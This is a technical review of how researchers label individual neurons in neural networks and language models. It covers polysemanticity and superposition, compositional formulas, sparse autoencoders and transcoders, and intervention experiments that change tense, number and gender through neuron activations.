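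| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb only | 1 | 0 |
| French only | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised only | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French verb | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised verb | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Capitalised French word, not a verb | −1 | 0 |
| Capitalised French verb | 0 | 0 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers distinguish every kind of word except the last two. A capitalised French verb has the same activations as a lower-case English noun, because the three arrows cancel out. If capitalised French verbs are rare, the network loses little. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also works better in large layers. A cosine of 0 means that two directions don't overlap. Two random directions in a layer of 768 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 for the arrows here.

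Each labelling method gives a different account of these two neurons. If a neuron counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, a search for single tags would label neuron 1 "verb" and neuron 2 "French". Both labels fit well, but no neuron gets the label "capitalised", although the network represents capitals exactly as well as the other two properties. Anyone who counted the labels would wrongly conclude that the layer represents only two properties.

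A linear probe with weights of −0.5 and −0.87 would find the missing property, identifying every kind of capitalised word except capitalised French verbs. But a probe for one property doesn't reveal a neuron's other roles. Neuron 2 would rank first for both "French" and "capitalised", and a researcher who had trained a probe only for "French" would have no reason to suspect the second role.

To catch negative responses, the researcher could count a neuron as firing when its activation is far from zero in either direction. Among words with just one of the properties, neuron 1 would then match "verb OR French OR capitalised". This formula lists everything that affects the neuron, but it doesn't show that verbs raise the activation by 1 while the other two properties lower it by 0.5. A formula for LCA's neuron 1902 would also omit the activation's sign, which is positive for some verbs and negative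 for others.

The labels also depend on how the arrows happen to be aligned with the neurons. Here are the activations after turning all three arrows by 45 degrees:

| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| French only | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Capitalised only | 0.26 | −0.97 |

The layer holds the same information as before. But with the threshold at zero, neuron 1 now matches "verb OR capitalised" and neuron 2 matches "verb OR French". With the threshold at 0.5, both match "verb".

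Superposition would explain why polysemantic neurons are common, but finding such a neuron doesn't prove that superposition caused it. Feldhus and Kopf present polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

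### Telling an abstraction from a list

A formula such as "A OR B OR C" may describe one idea that the inventory has no name for, or three unrelated ideas. IoU can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on where the formula holds.

Mu and Andreas tried to separate them by eye when they inspected a random sample of 128 neurons from their image classifier. They called a neuron polysemantic if it fired for at least some unrelated concepts:

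| Judgement | Neurons | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, and the words in the formula are related | 50 | 39% |
| One visual idea, but the words are not obviously related | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of a named concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% |

This is the source of the often-quoted split between 69% meaningful and 31% polysemantic neurons. For a sample this size, the share of polysemantic neurons in the whole layer could be from about 24% to 38%, even if every judgement was right.

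The judgements affect the figure more. Someone who read only the formulas, such as the one for vertical rails, would probably have called all 28 neurons in the second row polysemantic, which would raise the total to 68 neurons, or 53%. The true figure could also be lower than 31%, because a judge may miss a real connection. For example, one neuron that contributes to the answer "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. Mu and Andreas present it as an example of polysemanticity or spurious correlation. Another judge might have called it an abstraction, because all three are bright and mostly white.

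New examples can help settle such cases. Suppose a language neuron has the formula "yesterday OR ago OR finished". If it responds to past time rather than just these three words, it should also fire on "previously" and "expired". But the test works only if someone has thought of the right abstraction. A neuron that doesn't fire on "previously" might still follow some other rule that covers the three words, so calling them "unrelated" means that nobody has found a relation yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural description in human language, and a neuron for such a concept would look polysemantic to any human judge.

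Judges also find connections that aren't there. A fairer inspection would mix the real formulas with random combinations of the same concepts, without telling the judges which were which. If they called 20% of the random combinations meaningful, the 69% figure would be too high. Bolukbasi and colleagues included random groups of sentences for this reason.

### Different texts, different concepts

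BERT's neuron 221 seemed to be about songs in one collection of text and dated events in another. To explain this, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concept directions, which have the same meaning in any text, from dataset-level directions, which correspond to a concept only within one dataset. A later study, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), interprets such mismatches as evidence that none of these concepts reflects what the neuron encodes.

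Superposition could produce the same symptom. After the rotation in the invented example, neuron 1 responds to verbs and to capitalised words. It would seem to respond only to verbs in a lower-case corpus, and only to capitals in a list of English place names. Each label would be correct but incomplete, because the neuron responds to either property wherever it occurs.

If the neuron reflects a dataset-level direction, its labels would be wrong outside the datasets they came from. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by mixing the datasets. If a BERT neuron responds to questions about songs in general, those questions should still activate it strongly when mixed with Wikipedia passages. If they no longer stand out, the neuron was not responding to songs in general, and combining the two labels with OR would produce another wrong label.

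### Labels for different ranges of activation

Most labels describe only a neuron's strongest activations, such as the top 0.5% in the image-classifier studies. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that this gives only a partial view. A layer may look interpretable at high activations but not at lower ones, or the reverse.

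Their method divides a neuron's nonzero activations into groups with a clustering algorithm, takes the lowest and highest value in each group as the limits of a range, and runs the search for formulas separately in each range:

label for range [τ₁, τ₂] = arg max IoU(L, τ₁, τ₂), over all formulas L

The neuron counts as firing only when its activation is between τ₁ and τ₂. Mu and Andreas's search is the case where τ₁ is the cutoff for the top 0.5% of activations and there is no upper limit.

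In the rotated example, neuron 1 activates at 0.71 on verbs and 0.26 on capitalised words. The method would return "verb" for the strong range and "capitalised" for the weak one. This pair of labels is more informative than "verb OR capitalised" because it also predicts which concept produces the larger activation.

La Rosa and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. They found some ranges of activation that weren't tied to any particular concept, which they call unspecialised activations. They also found cases where the concepts became more specific from one range to the next, which they call progressive specialisation. Lowering the threshold favoured some categories of label, such as scenes or colours, over others. In preliminary experiments, the networks used several ranges of activation in their decisions, so researchers can't safely ignore the weaker activations as noise.

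Labels for weak activations need particular care, though. Each extra activation range requires another search, which could find a formula that fits by chance. A range that covers many inputs also raises the IoU that a label gets by chance, so a high score there may only reflect how common the concept is.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several measures alongside IoU. One of them, label masking, hides everything in a picture except the parts the label covers and checks whether the neuron's activation pattern stays the same. This could also help with polysemantic neurons. If a neuron labelled "ice OR igloo" responds only when both are in the picture, hiding either one should lower the activation, and OR would be the wrong way to join the two concepts.

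### Word pairs in early layers

The value of a neuron's label may also depend on the neuron's layer. Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes and found that early layers tend to represent each word combination with several polysemantic neurons. Later layers had more neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the language of a text.

Joint representation lets a few neurons represent many word pairs. If each pair activates a different set of three neurons, 100 neurons can represent up to 161,700 pairs. The pair "credit card" might activate neurons 4, 17 and 60, each of which also responds to hundreds of other pairs. The best formula for neuron 4 would be a long list of unrelated pairs, and the label "credit card" would not fit any single neuron. A researcher could still identify the pair from the three activations together.

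Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found supporting evidence in current open-weight models. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, they looked for the neuron that best distinguished the phrase from other text. These neurons seemed excellent, with an average AUC of 0.988, but the context that activated each neuron most contained the right phrase in close to 0% of cases.

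The two results are compatible because each phrase is rare. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 10,000 tokens. With an AUC of 0.988, about 1.2% of the other tokens, or 120 tokens, will activate the neuron more strongly than the phrase does. The neuron helps to find the phrase, but naming the neuron after the phrase would be badly misleading. The same applies to rare grammatical tags, so a high AUC isn't enough to justify a label.

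### Giving a neuron several descriptions

If a neuron responds to several things, one answer is to describe each of them separately. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, do this with a series of language-model prompts:

1. GPT-4o reads the text passages that most activate a neuron and writes broad descriptions of what they have in common.
2. It splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #".
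3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a candidate description.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each candidate up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations.

To score a description, another language model reads it and predicts the neuron's activation on held-out text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. These are the ranges across the layers:

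| Model | Average descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting improved the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation, which leaves much of these neurons' behaviour unexplained.

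Liu and colleagues claim that their method, NeuronScope, outperforms earlier ones that write a single description per neuron. They don't test this numerically, because their measurements compare the full method only with a version that lacks the rewriting step. They compare it with an existing single-description method only through examples, and one of these suggests that the extra descriptions can be unnecessary. The older method described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to certain American cities, often in connection with a university, and listed Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and others. NeuronScope's three descriptions were the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These are one concept at three levels of breadth rather than three unrelated concepts, and the single description seems more useful than any of them.

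The number of descriptions is therefore a poor measure of polysemanticity. The clustering step groups descriptions by the similarity of their wording, not by the neuron's activations, so two ways of describing one pattern can end up in different groups. The sample also contained only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more things than others do. A stronger test would combine all of a neuron's descriptions into one prediction and check whether it is more accurate than a prediction from a single description on ordinary text, including passages where the neuron is inactive.

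### Groups of neurons and learned directions

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that no explanation of a single neuron can reveal a concept that the network spreads over several. Some researchers therefore label combinations of neurons.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for groups of neurons that are active together. They use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations by the product of two others:

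A ≈ Z Y, where no entry of Y is negative

The matrix A has a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Each column of Z is a feature, made up of a few neurons and their weights. Y records how strongly each feature is present on each token. In the invented example, the three arrows are the columns of Z, and Y contains a 1 for each property that a word has. The weights in Z can be negative, but Y has no negative entries because a word can't be French to a negative degree.

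Y links every feature to the tokens where it occurs, so a researcher can label the feature from those tokens in the usual way. The preprint *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that these features steered the models' output better than those of sparse autoencoders in tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and that the two kinds of feature were about equally interpretable.

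Shafran and colleagues also found that related features share combinations of neurons. For example, a network might use one set of neurons for verbs in general and add others for each tense. The shared neurons would then respond to several features, but because those features are related, "verb" would be a good label for the neurons. Some neurons that seem polysemantic when matched with narrow concepts may only need a broader label.

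Sparse autoencoders go further and learn new directions from scratch. A typical one calculates

f = ReLU(W x + b)

where x is the vector of activations, W and b are learned, and f contains many more numbers than x. Training adjusts the autoencoder until a weighted sum of the entries in f can reconstruct x, while keeping most of those entries at zero. If the rows of W were the three arrows and b were zero, the input for a plain verb, (1, 0), would give 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before the ReLU and 1, 0 and 0 after it. The autoencoder would have turned two polysemantic neurons into three features, each with one meaning. A French verb would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right two features would be active, though at half strength.

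The best-known evidence for learned features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which examined Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features, even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most features weren't copies of neurons. A sample of 100 random features was also significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons, which typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

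The autoencoders used to learn features reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the model may use the part they miss. One concept can split into several features, and a feature can fail to activate on examples that it seems to cover. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also learn mostly different features. Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A feature's label can also fit by chance or depend on the corpus, just as a neuron's label can.

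### The case for single neurons

Two studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons often used the final output of the feed-forward block, act(x W₁) W₂, when they should have used the outputs of act. By the final output, W₂ has already mixed the neurons together.

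Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for the model's preference for the right verb form. To check a set, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured how much of the preference remained. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons when they used the outputs of act than when they used the block's final output. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The same task needed about as many autoencoder features.

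Neurons in a small set can still lack clear labels. All 200 could be polysemantic, with agreement as one of several functions, and sentences built from four templates would never reveal the others. In a second experiment, on questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues automatically found 257 important neurons for one question, then picked out by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed a sensible chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but they were only 9% of the important neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

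Shabalin and Piotrowski tested more directly whether single neurons have clear meanings. They used an automated test of how easily a unit's activating examples can be distinguished from others to compare neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate a whole feed-forward block. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range of activations.

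A label can describe a neuron's strongest activations well and fail for the rest, which may reconcile the opposing findings about neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only about 64 active units per token. The layer they studied most has 20,480 units by their count, so an average unit would count as firing on about 0.3% of tokens. That is close to the 0.5% used for image classifiers. A label based on so few activations leaves nearly all of the neuron's weaker ones undescribed.

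They arrive at 20,480 by counting each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. In newer models, a neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the block's input, and σ is a nonlinearity that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For large positive g, the activation is therefore roughly g × u, which equals ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4. It is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. The weights behind these two sums point in nearly unrelated directions, so the inputs that produce positive activations may have nothing to do with those that produce negative ones. A neuron like this needs a separate label for each sign, and a search that merged the two would make it look polysemantic.

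Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the weights of features and neurons in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and found that many features are near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They were also far more likely than other features to reappear in a transcoder retrained from a different random start. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they made up between 48% and 78% of the features that reappeared, depending on transcoder size. With another type of transcoder, however, many features reappeared without resembling any neuron.

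Near copies of neurons were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would fit Gurnee and colleagues' findings. Labels for single neurons are therefore probably more trustworthy in the second half of a model, although neither study tested this with part-of-speech tags. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automated measures and studied only strong activations on single tokens.

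Even in later layers, some concepts don't have a neuron of their own. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active. The transcoder had features for red that combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the contexts in which one of these neurons and the matching feature were both active formed a group separate from the neuron's other uses. "Red" would be a correct label for that group of activations but not for the neuron.

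## Do labels predict what happens when a neuron is changed?

Labels sometimes predict what happens when researchers change a neuron, but much less reliably than they describe when the neuron is active. In two LSTMs, changing one neuron was enough to alter tense or disrupt subject-verb agreement. In transformers, researchers have usually had to change dozens or thousands of neurons together.

### What a good label should predict

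If a neuron represents grammatical number, moving its activation from its usual value for plural words to its usual value for singular words should make plural words in the output singular without changing anything else, such as tense or word choice. This should also have more effect than making the same kind of change to a randomly chosen neuron.

Here is an invented test in which a model would normally produce 200 plural nouns, and researchers shift one neuron at a time towards its singular value:

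| Neuron changed | Same noun, now singular | Any other change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 60 | 10 | 130 |
| Neuron B | 60 | 110 | 30 |
| Average random neuron | 4 | 8 | 188 |

The label "number" predicts the effect of changing neuron A fairly well. Changing neuron B makes as many nouns singular as changing neuron A does, but it also causes 110 other changes, so neuron B probably affects a lot besides number.

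The random neurons' activations should also change by about as much as the labelled neurons' activations. Changing an activation by 10 will probably disturb the output more than changing it by 0.1, whatever the neuron represents, so matching only the number of neurons can make the labelled ones look special.

### Which neurons a translation depends on

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. (The first author is Anthony Bau, not the David Bau who led *Network Dissection*.) Fifteen of the models translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. The researchers studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder.

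They first looked for important neurons without using any linguistic tags. They reasoned that if separately trained models develop similar neurons, those neurons are probably useful. One of their scores for neuron i was

MaxCorr(i) = max |ρ(i, j)|, over all neurons j in the other models

where ρ(i, j) is the correlation between the two neurons' activations on the same words. Setting the top 50 neurons to zero in an English–Spanish model lowered its BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only two or three.

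Many of the top neurons had little to do with grammar. A word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance in neuron 464's activation, and the word's identity accounted for 94% of the variance in neuron 260's.

Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating the neurons LCA ranked highest hurt translation less than ablating those ranked highest by correlation across models. This may be because LCA selects neurons that predict grammatical tags, while translation also depends on word order and the exact words. Ablating a correctly labelled tense neuron might lower BLEU by only a point or two, so a small drop doesn't show that the label is wrong. Testing the label requires checking whether the tense of the output changes.

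### Controlling tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues ran such a test on an English–Spanish model. They found the neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word, then set them to a new value while the model translated:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the original property, such as past tense, and μ₂ is its average for the desired one, such as present tense. If β is −1, the new value equals μ₂. More negative values of β push the value past μ₂.

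For tense, they changed only the single most predictive neuron:

| Attempted change | Only the new tense | Only the old tense | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
| Present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

The original tense disappeared from over 90% of the words, but often no tense replaced it. Bau and colleagues consider this a partial success. The result suggests that the neuron affects tense, but a word with no tense could also be a noun or a mistranslation. BLEU fell by about two points at the best success rate, so most of each translation probably stayed intact. The experiment lacks a comparison with random neurons, although random changes seem unlikely to put two-thirds of past-tense verbs into the present.

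Number and gender were harder to control. Changing five neurons succeeded in 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender, and changing more didn't help. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model spreads these properties over more neurons. Most Spanish nouns also have a fixed gender, so the model can change it only by choosing a different noun, which usually changes more than the gender. In one example, the translation of "the interested parties" changed from the feminine "las partes" to the masculine "los partidos", which usually means political parties.

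Larger changes also damaged the output. Setting a number neuron to 0.125 turned "las partes interesadas" into the correct singular, "la parte interesada". At 0.25 the noun became "cuestion" ("question"), and at 0.5 the whole phrase became "gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but meaningless. The output of an LSTM neuron normally lies between −1 and 1, but in the tense examples the researchers set neurons to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese.

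### Two number units in a language model

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested a single property on constructed sentences. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 neurons, which they call units, and was trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and checked whether it assigned "greets" a higher probability than "greet". They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time.

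Two units stood out. These are the accuracies in percent, with a dash where ablation reduced accuracy by less than 10%:

| Beginning of sentence | No ablation | Unit 988 ablated | Unit 776 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |

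Ablating unit 988 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and ablating unit 776 did so only when it was plural. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the singular unit and the plural unit. No other single-unit ablation consistently reduced accuracy to chance (about 50%) when the subject and the noun nearest the verb differed in number. The researchers tested every unit, so they could compare these two with all the others rather than with a random sample.

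They also traced how the units work. An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word t by

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ

where C̃ₜ is new information, the input gate iₜ controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old memory remains. The singular unit opens its input gate when it receives a singular subject. It then keeps its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0, so that "cars" doesn't overwrite the number of "boy". Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject until the verb and has unusually strong connections that push the number units' gates in these directions. Finally, the number units have clearly different output weights for singular and plural verbs.

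Neither unit was essential when the verb came straight after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that track whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, which is enough for easy sentences. Ablating these ten together lowered accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten (1,000 sets tested).

Ablation may have worked so well here because zero is fairly close to a value these units normally take. The singular unit stores a strongly negative number for a singular subject but responds little to plural ones. Setting it to zero therefore probably puts it near its normal state for a plural subject.

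### Shifting activations in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov tested two kinds of intervention on multilingual BERT, using English, Spanish and French text. They gave the model sentences with no words hidden, which it normally reproduces. They then changed selected neurons in one layer for every word with the feature under study, and recorded which words the model produced.

Their first intervention was ablation to zero. The second was a shift, which they call "translation" in the geometric sense. To change a word from value v to value w, it moves each selected neuron n by

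hₙ → hₙ + αₙ (qₙ(w) − qₙ(v))

where hₙ is the neuron's activation on that word and qₙ(v) is its average over words with the value v. The coefficient αₙ is largest for the top-ranked neuron and decreases to zero at the bottom of the ranking. After trying maximum values from 1 to 12, they settled on 8. Suppose the top neuron averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones. A masculine word with an activation of 0.2 would move to 0.2 + 8 × 0.3 = 2.6, far beyond the feminine average.

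The error rate is the share of words that the model no longer reproduces correctly. To find out whether the errors were the intended ones, Antverg and Belinkov also measured "correct lemma, wrong value", which counts outputs that keep the word's lemma (its dictionary form) but change the feature. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" doesn't.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, they changed the 50 neurons with the largest differences of averages:

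| Intervention | Correct lemma, wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 37% | 49% |
| Ablation | 0% | 1% |

About three-quarters of the errors after the shift were of the intended kind. Shifting random neurons sometimes raised the error rate a little, and shifting neurons from the bottom of the rankings had no effect. The rankings therefore identify neurons that can change the labelled feature.

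Ablation was generally ineffective. Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually did not change the output. Ablating 600 to 700 mostly produced meaningless punctuation rather than words with a different gender or tense.

The "correct lemma, wrong value" measure is useful, but it doesn't account for a word's other features. If a gender shift turned the Spanish adjective "rojos" (masculine plural) into "roja" (feminine singular), it would count as a success even though the number had changed too. The many Spanish nouns with only one gender also can't count as successes, so even a neuron that controlled gender perfectly would score below 100%.

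### Why the best ranking for a probe was not the best for interventions

For interventions, the difference of averages usually did best and the Gaussian method worst, almost the reverse of their order when a probe used small sets of neurons. These are the "correct lemma, wrong value" results for layer 12 of multilingual BERT, at the point where changing more neurons brought little improvement. The number of neurons changed is in brackets:

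| Feature | LCA | Gaussian | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a network encodes overlaps with the information it uses but isn't identical to it. They also suspect that the Gaussian method did well in probing partly because its probe memorises well. An intervention removes that advantage because it uses only the method's ranking of neurons.

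Redundant neurons could contribute to the reversal. The Gaussian method tends to select only one of several neurons that carry the same information, so an intervention would change that one and leave the others unchanged. The difference of averages ranks all of these neurons highly, so an intervention would change them together.

The shift formula also favours the difference of averages. If a feature has two values, the total distance that the neurons move is

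Σ αₙ |qₙ(w) − qₙ(v)|

This ranking sorts neurons by the difference that the formula multiplies by αₙ, so no other ranking can produce a larger total shift. Its stronger effect may partly come from moving the activations further. Consistent with this, it also caused more unintended errors than the other rankings. A fairer comparison would adjust the shifts so that each set of neurons moved the same total distance.

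Distance can't be the whole explanation, because LCA did about as well as the difference of averages in XLM-R. For English tense in layer 7 of that model, LCA's neurons reached 34%, compared with 9% for the difference of averages.

Results also varied with the model and feature. In a BERT trained only on Spanish, shifting 30 neurons in layer 2 changed grammatical number in 61% of cases, while shifting 60 neurons in multilingual BERT changed it in 35%. English number was hard to control even in an English-only BERT, where the difference of averages reached 9% to 22%, depending on the layer.

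### Testing labels written by GPT-4

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the original evaluation and tested those descriptions by observation and by intervention.

The observational test used sentences containing words that fitted each description and sentences containing words on which the neuron fired. The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. One neuron, described as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", fired on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. The original scores did not predict these results (correlation −0.1).

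Huang and colleagues show how a bad description can get a high original score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of both years. The original evaluation included only five random passages, which would very rarely contain "2001", so it would almost never reveal the mistake. However, the new test counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas the original score gave most weight to strong activations, so some of the apparent failures may be weak activations that the descriptions never covered.

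The intervention test swapped activations between sentences. For example, GPT-2 XL might process "The year after 2023 is" with some neurons set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. One advantage of this method is that every neuron gets a value it had on some input, although the combination of values may still be unusual.

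Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, naming capital cities and choosing a verb's tense. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how well the relevant description had scored and changed different percentages of them. They compared the results with those from changing neurons chosen at random, and from changing neurons that were highly active on the concept's words and not on other words. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for number expressions, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing them by their activity worked far better in every case. In the first layer, changing the top 20% of neurons chosen this way produced 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

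A neuron's label can be correct even if swapping the neuron's activations has no effect. For example, a neuron that has the same activation on every year deserves the label "years", but swapping its value for 2000 with its value for 2023 changes nothing. This can't fully explain the poor results, though, because the neurons chosen by activity did well on the same tasks.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected change in the output. Where changing a set of neurons did work, the set contained hundreds. Using the GPT-4 descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would usually work no better than choosing at random.

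### Changing the input is a weaker test

Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas with "copy-paste" examples. They pasted a concept from a neuron's formula into a picture, or added a word from the formula to a sentence, and showed that this could change the model's answer to one that the neuron makes more likely.

Neuron 39 responds to "nobody" in the second sentence of a pair and favours "contradiction". If the first sentence is "Two boys are playing football", we could change the second from "Boys are playing" to "Boys are playing and nobody is asleep". If the model then switches from "entailment" to "contradiction", the label has helped us predict a mistake.

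But the new word can affect all 1,024 neurons in the layer, so the switch doesn't show that neuron 39 caused the mistake. We could also have predicted the mistake without looking inside the network, because "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction in the training data.

A stronger test would add the word but hold neuron 39 at its original activation. If the model returned to "entailment", the mistake would depend on the neuron. If it still predicted "contradiction", other neurons would be enough to produce the mistake. Researchers could also leave the sentence unchanged and raise only the neuron's activation. Copy-paste examples are still useful for finding sentences that a model misclassifies, which doesn't require knowing which neuron is responsible.

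### Concept neurons compared with random sets

Changing many neurons together in newer models can have large and fairly specific effects. For example, changing the neurons that Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected in Llama 3 affected the next word's part of speech far more than changing random ones did. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on three models that accept sound as well as text, in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. Their labels were emotions, animals, spoken languages and the speaker's gender, rather than grammatical categories.

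They selected feed-forward neurons that were unusually active both for recordings with a label and for written descriptions of it. To make a model hear an angry voice as happy, they shifted these neurons by a multiple of the difference between their average activations on written descriptions of happy and angry speakers. They also tried five equally large sets of random neurons for each label:

| Model | Labels where the selected neurons beat random sets | Tasks where ablation hurt the labelled task first |
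|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 | 2 of 4 |

The counts in the middle column are corrected for testing 72 labels. Random sets of neurons are a necessary comparison because shifting them can also change the output. Qwen2.5-Omni described 20% of silent recordings as happy without any intervention. Shifting the selected neurons raised this to 100%, but shifting one of the random sets raised it to 45%.

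The last column comes from setting more and more neurons to zero. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition began to decline after Lin and colleagues ablated 1,618 emotion neurons, while performance on the other three tasks did not decline until they had ablated 71,812. This is good evidence that the neurons have a specific role as a group.

This result doesn't show that each neuron's label is justified, because many of the 1,618 neurons could make no difference. In the shift experiment, the random sets also matched the selected ones in size but probably not in distance moved. The researchers had chosen the selected neurons for their large differences between labels, so the same formula would usually move random neurons less.

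### Grammatical number in sparse autoencoder features

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) also studies subject-verb agreement. It examines features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, mainly in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer transformer. Its results therefore don't give a success rate for neurons, but the same problems of interpretation apply.

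They measured a model's preference for singular verbs with the logarithm

ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

and combined the results for 367 verbs, such as "makes" and "make". Their score for an intervention falls if the change makes either form of a verb much more or less likely overall, or alters the total probability of words that aren't verbs. It therefore rewards changes that affect number and little else.

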